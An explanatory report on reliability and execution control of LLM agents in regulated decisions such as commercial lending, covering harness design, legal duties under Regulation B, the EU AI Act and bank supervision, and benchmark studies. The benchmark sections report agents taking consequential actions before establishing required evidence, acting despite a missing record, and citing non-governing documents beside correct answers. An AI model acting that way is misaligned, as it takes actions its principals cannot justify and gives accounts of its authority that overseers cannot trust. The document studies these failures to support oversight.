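# Reliability and execution control of LLM agents in regulated, high-stakes decisions

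## Agents, corporate files and regulated decisions

An AI agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can choose steps, call other programs and act on the results. Banks, insurers, law firms and health providers use agents to read documents and to recommend or make decisions about customers, clients and patients. They must be able to justify some of these decisions later to the person affected, a court or a supervisory authority. For those decisions, the organisation needs a correct answer and also needs to know which documents the agent relied on, which rule it applied, and whether anyone with the authority to decide did so.

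In *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of the financial firms it surveyed were adopting agents and 23% had moved beyond pilots. The sample leans towards young technology firms, with 203 of them and 149 traditional institutions. Adoption was 57% among the technology firms and 45% among the traditional institutions, so the rate for ordinary banks is probably closer to 45%.

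The work is mostly paperwork. *Agents for financial services*, a product announcement by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one agent that assembles files on corporate customers, reviews the source documents and prepares doubtful cases for compliance staff. Another checks financial statements for consistency. In lending, American Banker's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (2026) reports that an agent saves one bank a lot of time, and PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) notes that a computer may have assessed a company before any banker sees its request.

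### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, query a database or remember yesterday's session, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out. The harness is the software around the model that makes these things possible by giving it tools, passing it information and carrying out its calls. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use "harness" only for the part that runs the loop and call the added tools and memory a "scaffold", while Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, include tools and memory in the harness. The wider sense is more useful for questions of control, because an organisation can change any of this software without changing the model.

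The loop runs roughly as follows. These steps come from the harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), and other harnesses differ mainly in detail.

1. The harness sets up the standing instructions and the list of available tools.
2. It assembles the context, meaning the text that the model will receive on this pass: the instructions, the task, and whatever earlier passes produced.
3. It sends the context to the model and gets text back.
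4. It checks whether that text is a finished answer or a request to use a tool.
5. If the text is a tool request, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context.
6. If the context has grown too long, the harness condenses it. Then the next pass begins at step 2.

The loop stops when the model gives an answer instead of requesting another tool. Developers often add their own stopping condition, such as a maximum number of passes.

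*GraphFlow* writes the same process as two equations. At step t, the agent receives an observation o(t) and holds a memory m(t). It picks an action by a decision rule π, a(t) = π(o(t), m(t)), and then updates its memory, m(t+1) = U(m(t), o(t), a(t)). In an agent built on a language model, the model largely implements π, and the memory is largely the text in the context. Anything the agent has read or written is therefore an input to every later choice, unless the harness removes it.

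A tool call, the request in step 4, is a short piece of text in an agreed format that contains the name of a tool and the values to give it. A call might be to search the file for "approval limit" or to divide one number by another. Nothing happens until the harness recognises the request and runs it. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness in which the model proposes actions and the software determines whether and how each one runs. Every proposal carries a fixed identifier so that the permission decision, the tool's output and the log entry can later be matched.

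Most tool calls only look something up, and an unnecessary search wastes a few seconds. A consequential action is a call that changes a record or has an effect outside the system, such as a payment or a refusal of credit. Both kinds of call can reach the harness in much the same form, as a tool name and some values, unless someone has labelled which ones are consequential.

### Documents, records and retrieval

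Banks have long automated decisions based on database records. Each record has named fields with fixed types and locations, so a program can read "total debt" without interpretation. Contracts, accounts, policies and emails are called unstructured because they have no such fields. The same fact may appear in a sentence, a table or a footnote. A contract may define "debt" in its own way, and an email may record a concession found nowhere else. In *SAGE*, Sedigin, Dalmia and Thoppanahalli (2026) describe company guidelines that mix narrative text, complex tables and images, and estimate that converting one such document by hand into structured material takes two to three days.

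The organisation's own rules are often in documents of this kind too. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) uses five invented procurement documents for a demonstration. They are modelled on ordinary company policies and procedures, and contain eleven rules for the process from purchase to payment. An agent working with such files reads the facts of a case and the rules for deciding it from the same kind of document, and may have to search for both.

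A person or a program must turn text into a value before a rule can apply to it. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes an invoice system in which a model extracts the total, the amount due and the vendor's name. The system then uses these values to route the invoice and update a database. Unless the system also keeps the passage that the total came from, a later user cannot tell whether an accountant entered the figure or a model extracted it.

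A large file may not fit into the context, so agents commonly rely on document retrieval. Usually, software splits the documents into passages, converts each passage into a long list of numbers called a vector, and stores the vectors and passages in a vector database. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the agent searches, the software converts the query in the same way, finds the passages with the nearest vectors and returns their text, which the harness adds to the context. The model can write its own queries and search again with different words if the first results are inadequate.

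Retrieval is attractive for regulated work because the answer can rest on a text that a person can look up. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents in Law*, describe this as moving authority from the model's internal parameters to statutes, case law and legal databases. They also require a retrieved legal source to be traceable and correct for the jurisdiction and date. Similarity in meaning to the query doesn't ensure either condition. A repealed statute or a withdrawn bank policy can match a query very well, which is one of several ways documents can mislead an agent.

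### Regulated, high-stakes decisions

For the purpose of judging agents, a decision is regulated and high-stakes when it affects someone's rights or money, someone is entitled to demand reasons for it, and a named person or institution is accountable if it is wrong.

All three features are needed. A company that moves a factory abroad may risk a lot of money, but outsiders can seldom require it to explain the choice. A hospital department may be responsible for the reply to a routine question about visiting hours, but the reply may harm nobody. Loan refusals, rejected insurance claims and denials of cover for treatment usually have all three features, though the exact legal requirements vary by country and sector.

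The third feature is less settled in practice than it sounds. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked who should be accountable for AI in finance, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated institution, compared with 18% of financial firms. The firms' most common answer, at 35%, was that it depends on the case. A bank that takes this view and deploys another company's agent may find, after a bad decision, that its supervisor holds the bank primarily responsible.

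The definition applies to the decision, not the software. An agent that only drafts a credit memo does not make the decision, but if the officer who signs the memo relies on its figures, the quality of the decision still depends on the agent's work.

### The loan file

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer that earns $2.0 million a year applies to its bank for credit that would bring its total debt to $6.4 million. Its ratio of debt to earnings, a common rough measure of whether a borrower can carry its debt, would be 6.4 / 2.0 = 3.2.

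The file contains both the old and current versions of the bank's lending policy. The old version allows a junior officer to approve credit up to a ratio of 3.5, while the current one requires a senior officer to review credit above 3.0.

| | Old policy | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold ratio | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Debt at the threshold, with earnings of $2.0 million | $7.0 million | $6.0 million |
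| Position of the $6.4 million request | $0.6 million below | $0.4 million above |
| Who may approve | Junior officer | Senior officer, after review |

The arithmetic is easy. The difficulty is that the same correct ratio leads to a different procedure under each policy, and only one of those procedures is in force. The policies set who may decide on the loan, not whether the manufacturer is a good borrower. If a junior officer had approved the loan, the bank would have broken its own rules even if every instalment were paid on time.

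Suppose the bank gives the file to an agent and asks for a recommendation. On the first pass, the model requests a search for the debt and earnings figures, and the harness returns passages from the application and the accounts. On the second, it requests the division and gets 3.2. On the third, it requests a search for the approval limit. The two policies are likely to have nearly the same wording but different limits, so the search may return either passage or both. The agent's next step depends on how much freedom the bank has given it.

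### From loose governance to a scripted workflow

LLM systems range from loosely governed agents to fully scripted workflows. A loosely governed agent gets a goal, the documents and written instructions, and chooses its own steps with no outside check on them. In a fully scripted workflow, a programmer fixes every step and branch beforehand. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, an early statement of the distinction, defines workflows as systems in which predefined code paths direct the models and tools, and agents as systems in which the model directs its own process.

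*Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (2026) compares a fixed workflow with an agent that has the same tools and must fill in the same fields. The workflow runs its stages in a set order, while the agent can choose its next action based on what the last one found. This is an advantage when a file contains something nobody planned for.

The choice between an agent and a workflow is still too coarse, because who performs each activity and who directs the whole process are separate questions. Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026) make this distinction in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*. Either role can go to a person, a set of fixed rules or an agent. For example, a loan officer may run the process and hand the fraud check to an agent, or fixed rules may run it and call on a model only to read the accounts. *GraphFlow* (2026) is close to the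 second arrangement, with a diagram that fixes the flow and a model that makes decisions only at the points the diagram marks for it.

On the loan file, four positions along the range would look like this:

| Design | What happens to the manufacturer's request |
|---|---|
| Loosely governed agent | The model searches as it sees fit, settles on a policy and records an approval or a referral. |
| Agent with outside checks | The model searches as it sees fit, but the harness will not record an approval until fixed conditions hold. |
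| Workflow with model steps | Code orders the steps. A model extracts debt and earnings, and code computes the ratio and applies the current threshold. |
| Fully scripted workflow | Staff enter the figures in a form. Code does the rest, with no model involved. |

Under Reid and colleagues' test, a system without the loop is not an agent, which clearly excludes the last row and usually the third. Organisations still sell and discuss much of what is in the third row as agents. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed or pilot systems and found that 16 used steps set out in advance. One of these, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, and the model has latitude only within each stage. Only one of the 20 systems explored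 without such constraints, and it ran in a sealed test environment. These proportions are a rough guide at best, because the researchers found their first teams through their own professional network and the interviews date from 2025. The teams' stated reason for limiting the systems' freedom of action, which was to get behaviour they could control, is more durable.

Execution control is any mechanism outside the model that decides which steps may run, in what order and under what conditions. Examples include a fixed sequence of stages, a permission attached to a single tool, and a pause in the harness that holds a payment until a person approves it. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) includes in its definition of a harness at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience, and ranks polite instructions to the model as the weakest control. When the bank writes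 "always use the current policy" into the agent's instructions, it is giving guidance, which the model may well follow. The bank has execution control if the harness blocks any approval above 3.0 from being recorded without a senior officer's sign-off, and the block holds even when the model has read the wrong policy.

Macedo's condition is easy to meet, though. A cap on the number of passes would meet it, but would not stop a junior approval at 3.2 on the third pass. A bank therefore learns little from the presence of a control until it knows which steps the control governs. Execution control also differs from monitoring, which observes a run and may raise an alarm but blocks nothing unless someone connects the alarm to the harness.

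Controlling the steps also does not ensure that their content is correct. The 3.0 rule is applied to whatever ratio the model produces, whether or not that ratio is right. If the model had missed some of the manufacturer's debt and arrived at 2.9, the harness would have worked as designed and let the approval through.

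## What the law requires of a decision made with an agent

An organisation that uses an agent for a regulated decision may have legal duties to give reasons, keep records, provide human oversight and manage the agent's risks. Meeting one of these four duties does little to meet the others, though discussions of "explainable" or "compliant" AI often treat them as one. For example, a bank could give an applicant an honest reason for a refusal after deleting the records of the decision, or keep complete logs of an agent it had never tested.

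In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has rules on giving reasons and keeping records for credit decisions. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, has rules on logs and human oversight. The duty to manage the tool comes mostly from bank supervision. Supervisors in Canada and the United States have taken nearly opposite positions on generative AI.

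| Duty | Example of a rule | What a bank would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Give reasons | Regulation B, section 1002.9 | The factors that actually led to the refusal, in specific terms |
| Keep records | Regulation B, section 1002.12; AI Act, Articles 12 and 26 | The application, the information used to judge it, and the system's logs |
| Provide human oversight | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A competent person with the authority and the means to override the system |
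| Manage the risk of the tool | General risk management duties in the US; Guideline E-23 in Canada | What the agent may do, how the bank tested it, and who answers for it |

### Reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B treats a refusal of credit as "adverse action", and what the lender must tell a business depends on the business's size. BankersOnline's *Denying large commercial applicant* quotes the rule for companies with gross revenue above $1 million in their previous financial year. The lender must report the decision within a reasonable time, orally or in writing, and must give written reasons if the company requests them in writing within 60 days. The regulation doesn't define a reasonable time, but America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action Notice Requirements for Business Credit Applicants* explains that 30 days from a completed application is safe. Smaller businesses have rights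 closer to a consumer's, and the lender must either give them reasons or tell them they can ask.

The manufacturer in the loan file earns $2.0 million a year, so its revenue must be above $1 million and it would have to ask the bank for its reasons. A bank can avoid sorting companies by size, because the official commentary from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance bureau, allows a lender to use the small-business procedure for every company. If a bank with an agent does this, sending the right notice no longer depends on whether a model read the revenue figure correctly.

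A lender's reasons for refusing credit must be specific. It may not simply cite its internal standards or a failing credit score, according to the regulation, as quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a forum thread for compliance staff. "Your request did not meet our lending policy" would therefore fail, while "Your debt would be 3.2 times your earnings" would probably pass if that ratio led to the refusal. Although that sentence of the regulation refers to consumer notices, a bank would be unwise to give vaguer reasons to a larger company such as the manufacturer, because under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself, a statement of reasons is acceptable only if it contains the specific reasons for the action.

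The commentary also requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. This is harder for an agent to satisfy. Suppose a senior officer refuses the loan because the manufacturer depends on one customer, but the agent, which has the ratio in its context, drafts a letter that gives the ratio as the reason. The letter is specific and its arithmetic is right, but the reason is wrong. To prevent this, the bank would have to record the officer's reason when the decision is made and draft the letter from that record, because an explanation that a model writes afterwards does not establish what led to the decision.

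A bank can state its reason for a refusal accurately even if that reason rests on a factual error. If the agent counted one debt twice and the bank refused because of the inflated ratio, a letter citing that ratio would describe the bank's reasoning correctly. The duty to give reasons gives the manufacturer something to dispute, but it does not make the decision sound.

A lender that uses a complex algorithm must still give specific reasons for its decisions. In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular, summarised in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, stating that this applies even when the lender cannot tell how the algorithm reached its result. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The requirement to give specific reasons remains because it is in the Act and the regulation, which the circular only interpreted.

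A refusal can also happen earlier than a bank expects. According to the CFPB, a lender has denied an application if it evaluates a person's information, decides that it would not approve the request and tells the person so. The bureau's example is a consumer who is told that a bankruptcy rules out a mortgage. An agent that answers customers' questions could deny an application this way in a chat message without recording a refusal in the bank's database, and a harness that guards only the database would not catch it. Refusing to extend a business loan is also adverse action if the borrower applied through the lender's normal procedure, according to the commentary in BankersOnline's *Part 1002*.

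### Records of the decision

Section 1002.12 of Regulation B requires the lender to keep the application and any other written or recorded information used to evaluate it. This duty is separate from the duty to give reasons and can apply even when there is no decision to explain. For example, if an applicant never supplies missing documents, the lender must still keep its records, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

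For consumer applications, the lender must keep the records for 25 months after it notifies the applicant. For a company of the manufacturer's size, the minimum is 60 days, or 12 months if the company asks in writing within those 60 days for the reasons for the decision or for the bank to keep the records. Few banks would want to keep records for only 60 days when a loan lasts for years, and other laws may require them to keep records longer.

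With an agent, it's less clear what counts as information "used" in evaluating an application. If the search for the approval limit returned both policies, the model may have relied on either. The regulation predates agents and does not settle whether a passage the model received but perhaps ignored belongs in the file. The cautious course is to keep everything the model received. This takes planning, because a harness that condenses a long context discards the original passages unless it saves them elsewhere first.

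### Logs and human oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists by use in an annex. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a lending agent is normally the deployer, but a bank that builds one for its own use may be both.

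Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed with the ability to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risky situations and monitor how the systems operate. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep these logs with the documentation that financial law already requires. The logs record the system's operation, whereas Regulation B covers the material behind a particular credit decision. A log entry showing that the agent searched for "approval limit" at a certain time might satisfy Article 12, but unless the bank also kept the passage the search returned, nobody could tell from the log which policy the agent had read.

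Article 14 requires the provider to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

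Under Article 26, the deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Showing an officer only the agent's memo and an "approve" button would be poor evidence of compliance. The bank would have to show that the officer could open the accounts and the policy, had time to do so, and had the authority to reject the recommendation. Even then, such reviewers may not catch many errors in practice, and regulators also have doubts about whether they do.

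These articles do not yet bind lenders. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which are those in the annex's list of uses. A bank that deploys a consumer lending agent today has about a year to prepare, and it may find it hard to add logging and override functions to a supplier's product that was designed without them.

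### A company loan under the AI Act

The annex includes systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. A natural person is a human being and a company is a legal person, so the manufacturer's loan appears to fall outside the category, even though $6.4 million of debt and perhaps many jobs depend on the decision. The same agent, with the same tendency to rely on old policies, would be high-risk if it assessed a $5,000 loan to one of the manufacturer's employees.

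The line is less clear for smaller businesses. A sole trader is a natural person, so an assessment of the trader's creditworthiness would probably count even if the money is for the business. Banks also often require a company's owner to guarantee its loan personally. If the agent reads the owner's tax returns and assesses whether the owner could pay, it is evaluating a natural person even though the borrower is a company. To stay outside the category, a bank would have to define the agent's purpose narrowly and make sure staff did not use it for anything else.

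Article 6 exempts a system with a listed use from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and only does something limited, such as a preparatory task for an assessment. An agent that sorts an individual's documents into folders might qualify. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and an agent that uses an individual's financial history to predict whether they will repay is very likely profiling them.

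Company lending falls outside the high-risk category, but the European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination still cover it and include expectations for automated credit models. The AI Act's specific duties on logs and oversight don't apply to the manufacturer's loan. The bank may adopt them voluntarily, since a single process for all borrowers is easier to run than two.

### Managing the risk of the tool in the United States

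The duty to manage the tool covers the agent's performance across all the files it handles, including those nobody disputes. For US banks, the main guidance on this used to be a 2011 document on "model risk", the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The three federal banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the new guidance with Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2.

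The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* uses "model" in a narrower sense than in "language model". It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving".

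The guidance covers very little of the work on the loan file. It excludes the language model that extracts debt and earnings because that is generative AI, the division of 6.4 by 2.0 because that is simple arithmetic, and the block on junior approvals above 3.0 because that is a fixed rule. If the bank used a traditional statistical score of the manufacturer's chance of default, the guidance would cover the score but not the agent that fetched it and wrote it into a memo.

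The same footnote states that a bank's risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for any tool outside the guidance. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) interprets this to mean that agents are still subject to risk management, though not to this guidance. The guidance is not binding even for the models it covers. Departing from it will not by itself bring supervisory criticism, although the agencies may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

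In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Such requests invite comments and often precede new guidance. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned. There was no public sign of it by late November.

In September, the federal banking agencies proposed new guidance on managing the risks of outside suppliers, which matters to a bank that rents its agent or the model inside it. In November, they gave the public more time to comment, according to *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, also gave them a list of questions, documents and risk tiers for inspecting AI, according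 to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that by October three federal regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

The closest thing to a replacement is OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners published on 4 November. Despite its name, which the OCC took from a recent executive order, it is about the AI that banks already use. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and its list of uses includes credit decisions.

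Its central idea is that controls should depend more on what could go wrong and how much authority the system has than on how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. On the loan file, an agent that can record an approval would therefore need stronger controls than one that drafts a memo, even if both use the same model.

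Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank might document before deployment: what the agent is and isn't for, who may start it, which data and systems it may access, what actions it may take, and when a person must review its work or suspend the agent. The framework also distinguishes between a person who approves each output before use and one who monitors the system and can intervene. If the bank relied only on monitoring for the manufacturer's loan, the agent might record a junior approval at 3.2 before anyone noticed. The framework can inform an examiner's judgement, but it creates no enforceable standard or new regulatory expectation.

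### Canada and Singapore

Guideline E-23, the model risk guideline from Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated banks and insurers and defines a model broadly enough to include AI and machine-learning methods. Institutions should keep an inventory of their models, rate each one's risk, and match the strength of the controls to that rating from design to retirement. A bank handling the manufacturer's file would have difficulty arguing that the part of the agent that reads the accounts was not a model. It would have to show where the agent appeared in the inventory, what rating it had, and how the bank had tested and monitored it.

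The Monetary Authority of Singapore has also proposed guidelines on AI risk management, which explicitly cover generative AI and agents. Consultation closed on 31 January 2026. The guidelines would make boards and senior managers responsible for oversight, and would have institutions identify where they use AI, assess how much each use matters and apply controls throughout its life. Those controls include human oversight, so a lender in Singapore would need a plan for overseeing a lending agent whether the borrower was a person or a company.

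### Two views of the US exclusion

Leaving agents out of the April guidance has a reasonable defence. The 2011 document told banks to review each model at least once a year, and it lasted 15 years. Detailed rules for agents written in early 2026 might have committed banks to tests that no longer suited their systems by the end of the year. The OCC acknowledged that methods of validating advanced AI were still developing, in a risk report described in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to check that these systems operate safely.

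Critics reply that banks are deploying agents now and have to guess what a supervisor will later call unsafe. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about agents. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* also describes the agencies' position as silence, even though it treats the existing duties as clear enough to act on.

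The technology is changing quickly, which is a good reason to avoid prescribing detailed tests but a weaker one for leaving agents out of the guidance entirely. The April guidance is a set of broad principles, with no fixed schedule for validation and no penalty for departing from it. Canada has applied similar principles to AI without prescribing a test for each technology. The exclusion probably matters less than either side suggests, because it removed advice and left the underlying duties in place. But US banks have no way to know when they have done enough to meet those duties. If the manufacturer's bank tests its agent on 200 old loan files and the agent picks the wrong policy in three of them, neither the April guidance nor the November framework sets a binding standard for whether the bank may use it.

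## Correct, supported and repeatable decisions

If a bank tests its agent on 200 old loan files and finds three wrong answers, the agent scored 98.5%. The bank still doesn't know whether the agent opened the current policy when it handled the other 197 files, or whether a second run would produce the same three errors.

Outcome accuracy is the share of cases in which the final answer matches a reference answer, however the agent reached it. A single decision has evidential support if the agent established every fact the decision required, for the right case, before making it. Repeatability is how often the agent makes the same decision, or takes the same steps, when it runs again on the same case.

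None of these properties implies another. In the loan file, the correct answer is to refer the manufacturer to a senior officer, because its ratio of 3.2 is above the current limit of 3.0. An agent could find or miss that answer in several ways:

| What happens | Correct? | Supported? | Repeatable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refers the case because "large loans usually need it" and never opens the current policy. | Yes | No | Yes |
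| The agent reads the current policy and the accounts, but the accounts overstate earnings as $2.2 million. It calculates a ratio of 2.9 and lets a junior officer approve. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent finds the current policy today and refers the case. Tomorrow the same request leads it to the old policy. | Today only | Today only | No |
| The agent relies on the old policy every time and lets a junior officer approve. | No | No | Yes |

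The agent that refers the manufacturer out of habit would pass any test that checks only final answers. It lacks a fact it needed, which is slightly different from skipping a step. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) documents correct answers reached without the prescribed checks, but an agent could skip a check and still have every fact it needed from elsewhere in the file.

A measure of outcome accuracy is only as reliable as its reference answers. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known customer-service test because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a model that failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. A bank can usually check its own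 rules to see who may approve a loan, but two experienced officers may disagree about whether to grant it. When they do, matching the reference answer is weaker evidence that the decision was correct.

### When an action is supported

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, turn evidential support into a condition that a program can check. For an action a, let R(a) be the set of facts that the action requires. Then:

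Supported(a) if and only if every r in R(a) is established before a.

For a junior approval of the manufacturer's loan, R(a) would include the debt, the earnings, the policy in force that day, and a ratio no higher than that policy's limit. The actual ratio is above the limit, so nothing the agent read could support the approval. A referral would require the same figures and policy, and a ratio above the limit.

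Each fact must also apply to the case being decided. In Lin and colleagues' refund example, an agent that reads $49.99 on one charge has not established the amount of a second charge, even if the two amounts are equal. Similarly, the bank's limit for property developers would not support a decision about a manufacturer, even if the limit for manufacturers were also 3.0.

A decision is supported only if the agent consulted the evidence before making it, because a lucky guess can look the same as a careful decision afterwards. If an agent records a referral and then opens the policy, the referral is unsupported, even though the finished file contains the right document and the right answer.

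The condition also applies when an agent takes no action. An agent that declines to issue a refund must first have looked up the evidence that the refund is not due. Lin and colleagues call this "investigated non-action" and count an agent that stops early as a failure even though it has done no damage.

The support condition covers only the evidence available to the agent. A model may receive the current policy and still base its answer on something else, so support is necessary for a well-founded decision but does not prove that the evidence caused it.

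### Judging an action and taking one

Lin and colleagues based their test, SafeActBench, on this condition. Its 656 cases are set in invented working environments across six fields: customer service, engineering, legal and financial work, research assistance, smart homes and healthcare. In 86 cases, the agent only has to judge a proposed action. In the other 570, it must find the evidence itself, which takes about six or seven specific lookups in a typical case and 17 in the longest.

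An evidence ledger records each fact the agent obtains, the tool call it came from, and the person, account or document it describes. After the run, ordinary code replays the steps and checks that the agent had the required facts before each consequential action, used the right tool on the right target, and carried results correctly from one action to the next. No language model does any scoring, and the agents cannot see the list of required facts.

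Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two harnesses, and ran every case three times. One harness came from the model's own family of products and the other was common to all five. Overall success ranged from 37.7% to 67.2%. The best pairing was Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming:

| Type of case | Cases | What the agent must do | Best pairing's success |
|---|---|---|---|
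| Fixed proposal | 86 | Judge whether to allow, block or defer a given action | 97.7% |
| Investigated non-action | 175 | Find out why no action is due, then stop | 63.4% |
| Single action | 131 | Establish the facts, then take one correct action | 60.3% |
| Chain of actions | 132 | Take several actions in a fixed order | 60.6% |
| Branching workflow | 132 | Take several actions, some of which depend on others | 65.9% |
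| All cases | 656 | | 67.2% |

Most failures came from incomplete investigation. Across the ten pairings, agents stopped before finishing the required investigation in 21.7% to 62.9% of the cases where no action was due. When agents tried to act in the single-action cases, they did so before they had all the evidence 37.0% to 66.9% of the time. Agents that waited for complete evidence succeeded 93.2% to 100% of the time in nine pairings and 83.3% of the time in the tenth. In one case that still failed, GPT-5.6 Sol had every required fact about a bibliography but submitted it under the wrong identifier.

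The 97.7% and 60.3% figures come from different cases, so Lin and colleagues also tested three pairings on the same 100 cases in both forms. The agents judged 95% to 99% of the proposed actions correctly when they received all the evidence, but completed 28% to 52% of the cases when they had to investigate and act. A second control gave the agents a proposed action in both forms, so the forms differed only in whether the agents had to find the evidence themselves. The best pairing's accuracy was 100% when it received the evidence and 94.9% when it had to search for it, a much smaller drop.

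The small gap in the second control is partly due to scoring. The control counted only the verdict, while the main test also required complete evidence, so an agent that reached the right verdict after an incomplete investigation would pass the control and fail the main test. Together, the two results are consistent with agents that often identify the correct action before they have established that it is permitted.

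A success rate of 60% also doesn't mean that 40% of the actions were harmful. In one failed run, Claude looked up everything it should have and correctly withheld a refund, but labelled the outcome "block" instead of "defer". The lists of required facts depend on judgement. When Lin and colleagues had pairs of reviewers reconstruct the lists for 120 cases, the reviewers agreed 93% of the time on whether a fact was necessary and 87% of the time on whether the agent had established it. Reviewers disagreed with the scoring code on only five of 300 actions.

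In another experiment with three of the pairings, Lin and colleagues removed one decisive record from each of 43 single-action cases. The agents became more cautious but still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had queried the tool that should have returned the missing record. This suggests that looking for a fact and noticing its absence are separate skills, but Lin and colleagues could not confirm that the agents had seen the gap before acting. Warning the agents that missing evidence does not imply safety made no reliable difference.

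A claim by the requester that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory did make a difference. The agents then acted in only six, ten and six of the 43 cases. They may have treated the claim as suspicious, or it may have drawn their attention to the missing record. The equivalent on the loan file would be an agent that goes ahead when it cannot find the current policy, but is less likely to do so when the applicant's broker writes that the policy is "all fine".

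Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since this experiment, so the scores are probably out of date. The harness also affected the scores. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher on the 570 interactive cases in its own harness than in the common one, while the GLM model scored 6.8 points lower. A bank therefore can't assume that a model's score in one product will hold in another.

### The right action on the wrong authority

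An agent can also have the right documents but attribute its decision to the wrong ones. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) tested this with five invented company decisions and 13 records. Some records were policies in force, while others were drafts, expired waivers, research notes or rules for a different part of the business.

Salas used Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, and ran each scenario three times. In the simplest arrangement, software retrieved up to four records, and the model had to choose an action and cite the records that governed it. Its instructions were to reject drafts, expired waivers and research notes. It chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in six of them it cited records that did not govern the decision.

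The six errors came from two scenarios. One was a harmless cosmetic change to an internal tool, for which the model cited an exception for internal tools and a standard for public branding. The other was an unresolved proposal about biometric data, for which it cited a research note with no authority. Neither scenario had a governing record, so the model should have cited nothing. In the other three scenarios, the search found every governing record and the model cited no irrelevant ones. The errors may therefore come more from a tendency to cite something even when no record applies than from an inability to tell policies apart.

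Salas expresses the standard using two sets, the records that govern the decision (G) and the records the agent cites (C). The citations are sound when C contains nothing outside G. When the decision needs every record in G, they are complete only if C contains all of G. A credit memo that cited both the old and the current lending policy for the manufacturer's referral would be complete but unsound. An officer who opened the old policy would find that it did not require a referral.

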